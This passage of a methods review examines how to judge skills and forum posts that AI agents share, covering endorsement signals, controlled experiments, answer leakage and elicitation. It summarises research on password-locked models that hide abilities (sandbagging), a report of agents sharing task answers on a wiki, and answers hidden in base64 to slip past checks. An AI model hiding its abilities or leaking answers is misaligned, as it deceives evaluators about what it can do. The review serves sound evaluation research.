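That evidence weakened as the data grew. In Li's 7 February version, agents with more irregular timing were more likely to have owners with no Twitter followers, and promotional content was also more common among them. In the 12 February version, which has more than twice as many posts, neither was significantly associated with timing. Li concludes that each signal captures a separate aspect of human involvement, but it seems at least as likely that timing is a poor measure of human involvement. Between the two versions, the estimated share of autonomous agents also fell from 26.5% to 15.3%, and that of human-influenced agents rose from 36.8% to 54.8%, partly because Li changed the method.

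The main remaining support is a 44-hour shutdown in early February. Moltbook reset every agent's login, and Li argues that agents with active human operators should have come back first. In one passage, Li reports that they did, with irregular posters making up 87.7% of those who posted in the first six hours. In another passage of the same version, Li reports that the scheduled agents needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before the humans. These passages contradict each other about what the reset required. Chen and colleagues estimate that people steered 15–20% of active posters to some degree, a much lower figure, and nobody has resolved the difference.

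The exact share isn't crucial for judging endorsements. A person who has an agent write "this works" may have tried the tip, which would make the comment better evidence than an agent's automatic praise. Many endorsements from one person are a bigger problem, because they look independent when they aren't.

Li's evidence for this is much stronger. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, or 32% of all the comments in the earlier dataset. Almost all of those with a readable time stamp were posted on 5 February. When two or more of the accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap between them was 12 seconds. Almost all the posts they commented on had fewer than 10 upvotes, and their comments arrived about 12 minutes after the post on average, compared with 2.4 hours for ordinary comments. Li first concluded that one person ran all four accounts. The later version found that their comments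 were more varied than usual, which fits several operators or a script designed for variety. Either way, a new post that day could get several quick replies without any reader being interested in it.

The four accounts soon stopped, and their share of comments fell to 0.5%, but other high-volume accounts appeared, including one that wrote 8,337 comments in about ten hours. Another 174,282 comments, 39% of the later dataset, have no author name, so an observer can't tell how many agents wrote them. Li also cites an analysis by Lin and colleagues, which found that roughly a third of all messages on Moltbook were copies of viral templates.

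Upvotes are no safer as evidence. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* explains that each upvote adds a point to an agent's score, called karma, and each downvote takes one away. Li recounts that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed at the time. One person could therefore own many voters. Li also found 118 identical posts openly offering "Karma for Karma", a trade of votes regardless of content.

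Even honest votes seem to depend heavily on topic. Moltbook's skill file suggests things to write about, such as something the agent helped its human with that day. Posts that matched these suggestions made up only 2.5% of the total but averaged 38 upvotes, compared with fewer than 8 for other posts. They were also less promotional and read more naturally, so voters may have been rewarding some kind of quality, but there is no sign that they were rewarding accuracy.

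### Stars, downloads and marketplace ratings

Download counts on skill marketplaces reflect what people and agents expected from a skill's description, because they download the skill before they use it. Downloading is an action and so may seem like firmer evidence than a comment, but the count still includes anyone who deleted the skill after one failed attempt.

Stars have a different defect because GitHub users give them to a whole repository, a project folder that may contain many skills. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, collected 138,133 skill files, and 17,284 of them came from one repository and so have the same star count, whatever their quality.

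Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsVote*, checked whether GitHub stars at least identify well-made skills. They started with over 1.68 million skills and removed those with an invalid format, then duplicates, then low-quality ones. If good skills were concentrated in popular repositories, the share from highly starred repositories should have risen sharply at each step. It barely changed, and most of the remaining skills still came from repositories with fewer than 100 stars. They conclude that GitHub popularity alone is not a reliable guide to whether a skill is valid, distinct or ready to run.

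They also tested how a library of popular skills affects an agent's success rate. The library held about 10,000 skills that had passed their quality checks and came from repositories with more than 1,000 stars. Before each task, a separate agent searched the library and recommended suitable skills. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public software repair tasks. The table gives success rates without and with the library.

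| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.1% → 54.8% | 47.6% → 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 51.7% → 55.7% | 46.9% → 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% → 78.1% | 58.4% → 56.1% |

The library helped in three of the six cases and hurt in the other three. GPT-5.5's success rate on the hard Terminal-Bench tasks fell by 10 points. These skills came from popular repositories and had passed a quality check, and an agent had chosen them for the task, so none of these guarantees a benefit. The experiment doesn't show that stars are worthless, because Liu and colleagues didn't compare this library with one built from unpopular repositories.

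The defect counts in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' study suggest that stars do provide some information. The researchers ran 31 automatic checks for problems such as a description that doesn't tell the agent when to load the skill (52.3% of files), a heading that only repeats the skill's name (44.3%), and passwords or keys left in the text. At least one check found a problem in 91.8% of the files. Many of the problems are cosmetic, and the researchers warn against reading the figure as "92% of skills are broken".

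In repositories with at least 10,000 stars, 419 of 2,406 skills (17%) had no detected defect, about twice the 8% in the whole collection. By Bayes' rule, a defect-free file is about 2.4 times as likely as a defective one to come from such a repository. That ratio is better than the one in the invented example of the praising agent, but 83% of the skills in these repositories still had a detected defect. The checks also examine only the file, so they can't show whether an agent works better with a tidy one.

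Some marketplaces publish their own ratings. *Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined these ratings for 11,497 software engineering skills from four marketplaces.

ClawHub mainly checks whether skills are secure, and a secure skill may still do nothing useful. Both of its scanners, VirusTotal and SkillSpector, flagged the same 19.6% of skills as suspicious, and another 28.7% were flagged by only one. Manual inspection showed that VirusTotal tends to flag dangerous code, while SkillSpector tends to flag instructions that are too broad or ask for too much access. Using both scanners is therefore better than using one.

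SkillHub scores skills on criteria that seem closer to usefulness, including practicality, output quality and clarity, but the scores cluster near the top of the scale. Even for innovation, the weakest category, only 6% of skills score 5 or below. SkillNet grades skills Good, Average or Poor, and rates just 0.5% Poor for executability, meaning whether an agent can run them as written. The fourth marketplace, SkillsMP, publishes no ratings.

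Nearly all of SkillNet's skills avoid a Poor grade, so avoiding one is weak evidence that a skill is useful. As an illustration, if half of the skills were useless, including all those graded Poor, learning that a skill avoided that grade would raise the probability that it is useful from 50% to about 50.3%. Cao and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that SkillHub's scores describe the skill file as it stands and can't show whether the skill works in a new setting.

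A single rating for each skill may be the wrong format. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, gave the same skills to nine combinations of model and harness. On 32 of 87 tasks, the skills raised the success rate for some combinations and lowered it for others. An accurate five-star review from an agent using one combination could therefore mislead an agent using another.

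### Endorsement as a filter

Endorsements are a weak signal, but they take no extra work to collect and can still help agents and researchers choose which skills to test. Around two million skills have been published, so nobody can test them all.

Cheng and colleagues use download counts to choose which skills to study. They collected 124,425 records from two marketplaces, removed incomplete ones to leave 113,972, and then kept only the 65,048 skills with at least 100 downloads. They ran agents on tasks with some of these skills and measured the results, which also showed that ranking skills by relevance can miss more useful ones. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026), a study of how people write skills, used a stricter filter. Starting from 133,149 skills, it required at least 10 downloads a week and at least 8,000 stars, removed duplicates and took one skill per repository, which left 241. Both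 studies treat popularity as a sign that people really use a skill, and so as a reason to study it, but not as proof of its quality.

Suppose that 5% of the skills in a marketplace would help a certain agent, and that its owner can run 100 tests. Testing skills at random should find about 5 useful ones. If 60% of the useful skills and 30% of the others have at least 100 downloads, then 9.5% of the skills with that many downloads are useful, and testing 100 of them should find 9 or 10. Filtering by downloads nearly doubles the expected number of useful skills found, even though each skill that passes the filter is still more than 90% likely to be no help.

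The filter keeps the amount of testing low partly by ignoring skills nobody has found yet. In the example it discards 40% of the useful skills, and in practice a new skill has few downloads however good it is. The filter also works only if downloads are hard to fake. If a place in the testing queue becomes valuable, someone will write a script to inflate the counts, as someone did with comments on Moltbook.

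The owner can guard against both problems by using some of the tests, perhaps 20 of the 100, on skills picked at random from the whole marketplace. This gives new skills a chance of being tested. Over several rounds, the results would also show how often popular and unpopular skills help this agent, and so whether the owner should give the download count any weight.

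## How to test whether a message raised the receiver's success

To test a message such as a forum post or a skill file, an experimenter runs the receiving agent on the same tasks with and without the message, and a verifier scores every result. The two set-ups, called arms, have the same model, harness, tools, task instructions and limits on tokens and time, so only the message differs.

Using the same tasks in both arms keeps an easy batch from passing for a good message. In a paired design, each task gives its own difference:

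D = (success with the message) − (success without the message)

For each task, D is 1 if the agent succeeds only with the message, −1 if it succeeds only without it, and 0 if both runs end the same way. The gain is the average of D over all tasks.

*The Regression Tax* (2026), a study of why skills help and hurt agents, counts gains and regressions separately. For example, the agent that went from 34 correct newsletters out of 100 to 50 may have gained 16 and lost none, or gained 30 and lost 14 that it used to get right. The net effect is the same, but in the second case a user whose newsletter is one of the 14 is worse off.

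Running each task once with the message and once without it can't show which tasks the agent became worse at, because a model's output is partly random. If an agent succeeds half the time on a task with or without the message, about a quarter of such pairs will show a gain and about a quarter a regression, even though the message has no effect. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a critical review of skill evaluations, therefore distinguishes the number of results that flipped from the share of tasks on which the agent's chance of success fell. Estimating that share requires running each task several times with the message and several times without it.

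### Keeping the arms alike

*SkillsBench* starts every run in a new container, a sealed software environment with fixed versions of its programs. Otherwise, files left over from one run could help the next. The agents in both arms should also start with copies of the same memory files, and the experimenter should restore those copies after every task unless the test is about memory.

Measuring the agent without any message once and comparing every later post with that stored result saves money, but a useless post can then appear to help if the model's provider improves the model in the meantime. Chettupalli and Dingari (2026) simulated this situation in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*. They compared several statistical tests, each meant to pass useless skills no more than 5% of the time. With the stored baseline, the tests passed a useless skill 65% to 99% of the time. Chettupalli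 and Dingari conclude that running the agent with and without the skill at the same time matters more than the choice of test.

The safe comparison is between all the runs in which the message was available and all those in which it wasn't, whether or not the agent opened it. Another shortcut is to give every agent access and compare the runs in which the agent opened the message with those in which it didn't, but this can mislead because the agent decides when to open it. Zhang describes an experiment by Cho and Park in which agents succeeded more often when they retrieved a skill than when they didn't. Yet on the tasks where they retrieved one, they did worse than the same agents with skills switched off. The agents had evidently retrieved skills on easier tasks.

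### What to compare the message with

An agent that does better with a message than without one may not have learned anything from it. Extra text could make the agent work longer or more carefully, whatever the text is about. *SkillsBench* acknowledges that this could explain some of its measured gains, because its main experiment had no control condition with irrelevant text of the same length.

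*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) compared agents that received a data-science skill with agents that received equally long guidance about office supplies. The agents passed 67.5% of the tasks with the data-science skill, 66.9% with the office-supply guidance and 68.3% with neither. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in pass rates between the two texts runs from −2.2 to +3.4 percentage points, so the skill's content may have helped or hurt slightly, but a large benefit is unlikely.

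The control text has to be unrelated to the task. Chettupalli and Dingari tested a published skill on news style, with rules such as when to write "over" instead of "more than". As a control, they wrote general journalism advice that contained none of the graded rules. Claude Haiku 5.5 got 9 of 44 news briefs right with the general advice and only 1 without it. They think the advice led the model to apply newsroom conventions it had already learned. Advice on the same activity is still a useful control, but it only tests whether the specific rules add anything beyond general advice.

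Giving the agent a plausible but wrong version of the message tests whether it uses the content. For example, a post that says to split a newsletter into pieces of 4,000 characters could be changed to say 40,000. If the agent does just as well with the altered post, the number wasn't what helped. *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (2026) tested several variations of skills and counted how many answers flipped from wrong to right (helpful) and from right to wrong (harmful). For GPT-5.4-mini, a paraphrased skill produced 169 helpful flips and 6 harmful ones, a renamed skill produced 155 and 4, and a skill with swapped content produced 19 and 22. The benefit therefore depended on what the skill contained, and hardly at all on its wording or name.

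A test can show how much a wrong message hurts the receiver only if the receiver succeeds often enough without it. In one of Chettupalli and Dingari's task families, agents had to find the client with the most server errors in a log that followed undocumented conventions. Haiku solved only about 6% of these tasks unaided, so a skill with false conventions could barely lower its success rate. In another family, where Haiku solved about half, a false skill cut its successes from 10 to 1 in 26 tasks.

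Wrong advice can also help by accident. Chettupalli and Dingari wrote a mathematics skill full of bad shortcuts, and another model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, had a pass rate 5.7 points higher with it over 600 questions, though this difference was too uncertain to establish a gain. Without the skill, Nemotron ran out of tokens before finishing 35% of its answers, but the shortcuts cut this to 1%. This suggests that experimenters should check how runs fail before crediting the content of any message.

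Another useful test is to give the receiver the sender's raw notes instead of the post. These might include the commands the sender ran, the errors it got and the settings that finally worked. Turning the notes into a post may put the steps in a better order, but it may also drop an error message the receiver needed. If the receiver does equally well with the raw notes, the information helped, but there is no sign that writing it up did. If the receiver does worse with the notes, the reason may only be that it had too much to read, since notes are usually longer than the post. *SkillJuror* (2026) isolates the effect of organization more strictly by building versions of a skill that contain identical knowledge and differ only in its arrangement.

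If none of these arms differ, the tasks may be unsuitable. An experimenter can check this by adding a message that should help. *SkillCenter* (2026), which tests a large skill library, includes separate tasks that depend on conventions documented only in one skill, and gives agents that skill. If the experiment can't detect a benefit even then, it is unlikely to detect a smaller one.

### Leakage

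Leakage occurs when a message contains the answer to a test task, which raises the receiver's score without raising its ability to do other tasks of that kind. Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) reports that researchers found AI agents sharing answers to their assigned tasks on a public wiki.

*SkillsBench* has rules to stop skills from giving away the solutions to test tasks. A skill must not contain file names, paths, identifiers or constants specific to a test task, the exact commands that solve it, references to its test cases, or expected outputs. Contributors must take skills from public sources or earlier work, independently of the benchmark, and the task instructions never name the skill to use. An automated checker looks for violations, and people then review each task. The agent also can't see the reference solution or the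 test program.

These rules work for a benchmark that can reject a submission. An experimenter can't impose them on an existing forum post, but can save a fixed copy of the post and then choose the tasks. Chettupalli and Dingari generated new tasks with a program that turns a random number, the seed, into a log file or set of order records with a known correct answer. They registered each skill before a public source of random numbers published the seed, so no skill could contain the answers.

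To test this safeguard, they took a useless skill for the server-log tasks and put the answers to 300 public examples in it. Haiku passed 12 of 191 new tasks with this skill and 12 without it. If tested on the 300 examples themselves, it could presumably have copied nearly every answer.

Searching the message for answers is less reliable. In their simulations, a simple text search found every plain table of answers but missed all those encoded in base64, which makes data look like random letters. A search that decoded the tables found them all. No search caught a skill that contained a copy of the program that generates the tasks. Such a skill is a borderline case, because a program that solves every task of a given kind is a finished artifact and a good thing to share. But if it works only on the experimenter's artificial tasks, a second set of tasks from another source will show this.

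### Gain and normalized gain

*SkillsBench* measured a pass rate of 51.5% without skills and 67.3% with them for GPT-5.5 in the OpenHands harness, a gain of 15.8 percentage points.

An agent that starts at 90% can't gain 15.8 points. To compare agents with different starting points, researchers often divide the gain by the room left for improvement:

normalized gain = gain / (100% − pass rate without the message)

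For GPT-5.5 this is 15.8 / 48.5, or 32.6%. The skills closed about a third of the gap to a perfect score.

Normalized gain exaggerates small changes when the success rate is near 100%. An agent that goes from 96% to 98% has a normalized gain of 50%, although it solves only two more tasks in every hundred. An agent that falls from 98% to 96% has a normalized gain of −100%. Papers should always report the plain gain as well, as *SkillsBench* does.

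### More attempts and more agents

An agent that reads a long post spends tokens it could have spent on another attempt. A group of agents that share a message board also makes several attempts, so it would solve more tasks than one agent even if none of them read the board. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of communication from the effect of extra attempts by comparing team@k, the result of k agents that can communicate, with best@k, the best result of k agents working alone.

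They estimate best@k from a pool of solo trials. If s of n trials succeeded, then

best@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups that contain only failures. On one puzzle game, 6 of 64 solo trials succeeded, or 9.4%. There are 41,664 ways to choose three of the 64 trials, and 30,856 of them contain no success. So best@3 = 1 − 30,856 / 41,664, or 25.9%.

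Team@k has no such shortcut, so the experimenter has to run many teams and count how often at least one member succeeds. A team of three that solved this game 25% of the time would have gained nothing from communicating, even though it would look far better than a single agent.

Park and colleagues apply the formula to each task before averaging, which is necessary when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent solves half of its tasks 68% of the time and the other half never, for an average of 34%. A second independent attempt raises its success to 90% on the solvable half, and so to 45% overall. Applying the formula to the 34% average would instead give 56%, and a message would have to beat a target that two attempts can't reach.

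Best@k also assumes that someone can recognize the successful attempt. A programmer can do this with a good test suite, but the physician who wants a podcast would have to listen to three versions of each newsletter, which would defeat the podcast's purpose.

### Advantage at matched cost

Even when both sides of a comparison have the same number of agents, one may spend more. Zhang distinguishes the total effect of adding a skill, which includes any extra work the skill leads the agent to do, from its effect under a fixed budget. The total effect is enough for a user who cares only about results, but someone who could buy more attempts with the same money needs the fixed-budget effect.

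The experimenter should set the budget before the runs begin, because the message affects how much an agent uses. Zhang cites a study of web agents by Hajimiri and colleagues in which gains from added skills could disappear once the agent without them had up to 15 steps instead of 10.

Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, define an advantage at matched cost for whole groups of agents. Each agent works on its own tasks for many rounds, revising its skill files as it goes. In the social group, agents may also copy each other's skills. The solo group is identical except that copying is switched off. The advantage at total cost C is

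ΔJ(C) = J(social, C) − J(solo, C)

Here J is the average expected reward from the skills the agents are using in the last round before the group's total token use passes C. The total counts every agent's tokens, including those used to discover a skill and those used to choose, read and apply a copied one. Because the solo agents also search in parallel, a positive ΔJ(C) means that the group gained more from exchanging skills than it lost by using tokens on the exchange.

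Whether to count the tokens the sender used in its search depends on the question. An agent deciding whether to read an existing post can ignore them, because the sender has already used them. But a test of whether a forum makes its members better off as a group has to include them in the total.

Reward per token, a seemingly simpler measure, can rise merely because agents stop searching. In an invented example, every agent in two groups solves 60% of its tasks in each of ten rounds. Solo agents use 10,000 tokens a round, 8,000 of them to look for better skills. Social agents do the same for five rounds, then see that their peers have nothing better and stop looking, so they use only 2,000 tokens a round from then on.

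By the end, each solo agent has used 100,000 tokens and each social agent 60,000. If a round at 60% earns a reward of 0.6, each has earned 6, which is 0.06 per thousand tokens for the solo agent and 0.10 for the social agent. By this measure the social group is two-thirds more efficient, but it has no advantage at equal token use, because the solo agents were also solving 60% of their tasks when they had used 60,000 tokens each. The social agents' token savings are a real benefit but not a gain in ability. Jha and colleagues found much the same with one of their models, which spent less on learning when it could observe peers but showed no clear advantage when spending was equal.

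### How many runs

Small experiments often can't distinguish a useful message from a useless one. In one test of *CausalEvo* (2026), a method for agents to improve their own skills, the agent answered 17 of 24 cases correctly with the full method and 15 with a scrambled version. That is a gain of 8.3 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −4.2 to +25.

For two separate sets of trials, the standard formula for the number needed in each arm is

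n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power. To detect a rise from 34% to 44%, n is 7.84 × 0.4708 / 0.01, or about 370 trials per arm. A rise to 50% would take about 145 trials per arm, and a rise to 39% about 1,450. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the work.

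Pairing helps because it removes the variation in difficulty between tasks. Chettupalli and Dingari calculate that 137 paired tasks, or 274 runs in all, are enough to detect a gain of 10 points with 80% power. They test only for improvement, which needs fewer runs than testing for a change in either direction. An unpaired test for improvement would take about 580 runs, so pairing roughly halves the number of runs. The exact reduction depends on their simulated tasks, and other reasonable assumptions give between 105 and 160 pairs.

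With three attempts per task in each arm, they need only 50 tasks. That is 300 runs, slightly more than before, so repeating tasks doesn't save money. Repetition helps when suitable tasks are scarce, but it can't make 50 tasks representative of a wider class. For example, running one newsletter 100 times would reveal very little about other newsletters.

The experimenter also has to fix the number of runs in advance, unless the test allows for early stopping. An experimenter who checks after every task and stops at the first significant result will often stop on a lucky streak. In Chettupalli and Dingari's simulations, this practice led to useless skills being approved 20% to 35% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

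They use a betting test instead, which stays valid no matter how often the experimenter checks the results. The experimenter starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that the message will help before each pair of runs. In a simple version, each bet is half the money, so a gain multiplies the money by 1.5, a regression halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the message is useless, gains and regressions are equally likely, so the money doesn't grow on average and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. Reaching 20 dollars is therefore evidence at the usual 5% level that the message helped. Eight gains in a row would be enough, since 1.5 to the eighth power is about 25.6.

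Testing many messages creates the same problem on a larger scale. Among 100 useless posts, about five will pass by luck if the test has a 5% false-positive rate. An author can also keep resubmitting a post with small edits. Even with the betting test, a useless skill had a 42% chance of passing at least once in 20 submissions, so the standard has to get stricter with each attempt. Messages that pass also tend to look better than they are. When the true gain was 5 points, the average estimate at the moment of passing was 67% too high. Testing the message again on fresh tasks gives a fairer estimate.

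### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier can fail correct work or pass incorrect work. If it makes both errors at the same rate in each arm, the measured gain shrinks:

measured gain = (1 − a − b) × true gain

Here a is the share of correct results that the checker fails, and b is the share of incorrect results that it passes. If a is 20% and b is 10%, a true gain of 10 points is measured as 7 points, and the experimenter needs about twice as many runs to detect it.

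Errors that differ between the arms are worse because they can make a post seem to help when it doesn't. If the verifier accepts any audio file with the right name and length, a post that mentions both will raise the score even if the audio is gibberish. An agent without the post may also do the work properly and still fail if the verifier requires a format that the task instructions don't mention. Stating the format in both arms' instructions solves this second problem.

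*SkillsBench* accepts a task only if its reference solution passes every test. This shows that the verifier accepts one correct answer, but not that it rejects wrong ones, so an experimenter should also run the verifier on results with deliberate mistakes. People should also inspect some passes and failures from each arm without knowing which arm they came from.

Experimenters should decide how to handle crashes before the test begins. When Chettupalli and Dingari ran the *SkillsBench* tasks, technical failures left only 29 of 87 usable. If a run crashes for a reason unrelated to the agent's work, such as a server refusing the request, the experimenter should drop or repeat the whole pair. Dropping only failed runs from the message arm unfairly favors the message, even when it happens by accident. In simulations, excluding a fifth of that arm's failures raised the rate of false approvals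 from 2.9% to 9.9%.

### A protocol for one post

The post about turning a medical newsletter into a podcast would make a good test case. The following protocol tests whether the post helps an OpenClaw agent convert newsletters it hasn't seen before.

1. Save an exact copy of the post and any files it links to. Choose the receiver's model, harness version and tools, and make one copy of its memory files to use at the start of every run. Block access to Moltbook so that no arm can look up the post.
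2. Collect 150 newsletters published after the post, from several publishers. Include some on law or education to see whether the method works outside medicine.
3. Write a verifier that checks that the audio plays, transcribes it, and compares the transcript with the newsletter's articles. Try it on correct recordings and on recordings with a missing article, two articles in the wrong order, or an advertisement read aloud.
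4. Prepare five arms: no message, the post, an unrelated post of equal length, the post with key steps altered, and the sender's raw notes if its user will share them. Check every text for material from the test newsletters.
5. Set one token limit for all arms, including the tokens spent reading. Let an agent use what remains to check its work and try again, but don't show it the verifier's result.
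6. Write down the main comparison (the post against no message), the number of newsletters, the rule for crashes and the analysis. Publish this plan, or at least give it a time stamp, before the first run.
7. Run all five arms on each newsletter at about the same time, in random order and in fresh containers without real passwords or private mail. Record which files the agent opened, what it ran and how many tokens it used.
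8. Score every run, then report the gain with its confidence interval, the numbers of gains and regressions, and the results of the other arms.

The results might look like these invented ones:

| Arm | Correct out of 150 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 51 | 34% |
| Unrelated post | 50 | 33% |
| Altered post | 36 | 24% |
| Raw notes | 72 | 48% |
| Original post | 75 | 50% |

The gain is 16 points, and the normalized gain is 16 / 66, or 24%. If it reflects 33 improvements and 9 regressions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 24 points. The unrelated post made no difference, so extra text doesn't explain the gain. The altered post lowered the agent's success rate, which means the agent was following the steps. The raw notes helped almost as much as the post, so the sender's information seems to have mattered more than how the sender wrote it up.

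The result would apply to this model and harness at this token limit. If nearly all the gains came from the medical newsletters, the claim should cover only those newsletters. Finding out whether the agent can keep what it learned would take a retention test like the one for Mira.

The five arms take 750 runs in total. In *SkillsBench*, the average cost of a run ranged from about $0.15 to $23 depending on the model and harness, so this experiment would cost between about $110 and $17,000. An owner with less to spend could start with just the post and no-message arms, which take 300 runs, and add the controls if the post shows a gain. The owner would then need to rerun the first two arms alongside the controls, since the model may have changed.

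## Telling a new ability from one the receiver already had

Even in a careful experiment, a post could produce the same 16-point gain in an agent's success rate by giving the agent new information or by prompting it to do something it could already do, such as listening to the audio file before declaring the job finished.

Such prompting is called elicitation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, uses it to find out what a model can do at its best. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as prompting the model to plan, giving it access to a command line, picking the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticize each other's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times the compute would. A forum post is also a prompt, so some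 of what looks like teaching between agents could be elicitation.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as having an ability if it performs well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the ability. In the paper's example, translating single words from French to English, it is reasonable to ask the model to imitate a professional translator but not to paste in a French–English dictionary. Many posts fall between these two kinds of prompt because they mix encouragement with a few facts.

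### The argument from fixed weights

One argument concludes that a message can never do more than elicit:

1. A model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, determine what it can do.
2. Reading a message doesn't change the weights.
3. So reading a message doesn't change what the model can do.
4. An agent can do only what its model can do.
5. So a message can't give an agent a new ability.

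The second premise is true of the agents discussed here, but the first is ambiguous. If "can do" means what the model would do in response to some possible text, the weights determine that, so the model can already do anything a message could get it to do. By that standard it also already knows every phone number, because it could repeat any number typed into it. If "can do" means what the model does with a reasonable prompt, step 3 doesn't follow, because a model with the same weights can fail without the dictionary and succeed with it.

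Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, give a stronger version of the argument. They treat a trained model as a predictor that starts with a probability for each kind of task in its training data and updates these probabilities as it reads:

P(task | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | task) × P(task)

If training gave a task a probability of zero, no prompt can raise that probability. The researchers illustrate the limits of prompting with small networks trained to predict flips of coins with every possible bias. The best prefix, made of raw numbers instead of ordinary symbols, prepared the networks for a coin with a bias of 20%. No prefix fully prepared them for a coin that was equally likely to have a bias of 20% or 80%, although their training had included both kinds, because a prefix tends to settle the network on a single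 bias. Changing the networks' weights could solve the problem.

*LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in a language model with 5 billion weights, trained only on text up to the level of US elementary school. Worked examples in the prompt helped it slightly with elementary mathematics but not with later grades, and written explanations helped with neither. Even with 1,024 attempts at each Grade 8 problem, it solved fewer than half as many as a model of the same size trained on unfiltered text. Li and colleagues caution that learning from a prompt may be weaker at this size than in the largest models.

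These results make it doubtful that a post could teach a model a branch of mathematics that was absent from its training data, but most posts contain far less that is new. Suppose an agent reads that a certain shop marks its test orders with the code K7. Its model was trained on countless documents that state a rule and then apply it, so only the code is new. Genewein and colleagues allow for such cases. They don't count a coin with a previously unseen bias as substantially novel, and they admit that it is hard to say what would be for a frontier model.

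In theory, text can add to what a model with fixed weights can do, but only within limits. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some sets of questions, no model with fixed weights can produce every possible set of answers using prompts of manageable length. It also proves that when a model fails at a task without a prompt, adding one much shorter than the task rarely makes it succeed. But the paper cites a proof by Qiu and colleagues that a suitably built model can carry out any computation if the prompt describes it.

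The fourth premise fails because an agent has files and tools as well as a model, and a message can lead the agent to change them. If Mira had installed the browser that Doug described, it could have opened pages that it couldn't open before, without any change to its weights. Likewise, a script can do a calculation that the model would get wrong. So a message can give an agent a new ability, but it takes experiments to tell whether a particular message did.

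### Facts the model couldn't have known

An ability is most clearly new when it depends on information that was never in the training data, such as a private measurement, the settings of one company's server, or an event that happened after training. *SkillCenter* describes a test with 260 small tasks that depended on invented conventions, such as a custom formula for detecting errors in data. Four models solved none of the tasks they tried, either on their own or with irrelevant text of the same length. With the skill that documented the convention, they solved 72% to 100%.

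The researchers repeated the test with 18 real skills based on scientific papers, which recorded details such as the dose of a chemical. The success rate rose from zero to between 61% and 78%. This is an easy test for a message to pass, because the model only had to find a value in the text and repeat it. The server-log tasks that Chettupalli and Dingari designed require more, because the model has to apply undocumented conventions to a new log each time. Claude Haiku 5.5 got all 28 logs right with a skill that stated the conventions, and got none right without it.

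Which facts count as new also depends on the agent's tools. A model can't recall an event that happened after its training, but an agent with web search can look it up, so a post about the event may only save it a search. An agent can also repeat some measurements. For example, it could send longer and longer texts to a speech service to find the length at which the service cuts them off.

At the other extreme, the advice is something the model could have written itself, such as to plan first and check the result. The data-science skills that did no better than guidance about office supplies were close to this extreme, because a Gemini model had written them without human editing. *SkillCenter* reports a similar result for about 2,000 programming and data tasks, most of which the models could already solve. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 87% of the tasks unaided, 83% with skills from a keyword search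 and 84% with irrelevant text.

Specific rules may also be only reminders of what the receiver already knows. In Chettupalli and Dingari's news-style test, Haiku was given general journalism advice that didn't state the rule to write "over" instead of "more than". Haiku followed that rule in 12 of the 31 briefs where it applied, and in none without the advice. With the published skill, which states the rules, Haiku got 11 of 13 briefs right, compared with 1 without it. Some of that larger gain could still be elicitation, since Haiku evidently knew at least one of the rules already.

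### Abilities hidden on purpose

Greenblatt and colleagues built models with hidden abilities to study how easily testers can miss an ability. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability without the password by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples.

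For tasks with long answers, such as programming, training on one good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem also recovered performance on other kinds, and sometimes abilities hidden behind a different password. The method was less reliable when the researchers had no good examples to train on.

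Experimenters know that such models have the ability, so they can measure how often an elicitation method misses it. *The Elicitation Game* uses these models to compare methods. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) adds a version that should be harder to unlock, because its training also alters the model's internal activity when the password is absent.

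Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so these experiments don't measure what a forum post can do. But they show that a very small input can bring out a large ability the model already had, so a big gain from a short message isn't evidence that the message taught the agent much. They also show why an agent's failure is weak evidence that it lacks an ability. As Greenblatt and colleagues point out, a prompt nobody has tried might bring the ability out.

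In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose a measure for telling whether fine-tuning taught a model a new ability or elicited one it already had. They add up the model's prediction errors on each training example when that example first appears in training, then subtract the errors the finished model would make on the same number of new examples. The difference, in bits, estimates how much generally useful information the training put into the weights. They argue that elicitation and teaching produce different patterns in this measure as the amount of data grows. A message from another agent doesn't change the receiver's weights, so an experimenter has to measure its effect by comparing the receiver's results under different conditions.

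### Five comparisons

In each of these comparisons, the experimenter gives the receiver something other than the full message and checks whether the receiver does as well as it did with the full message.

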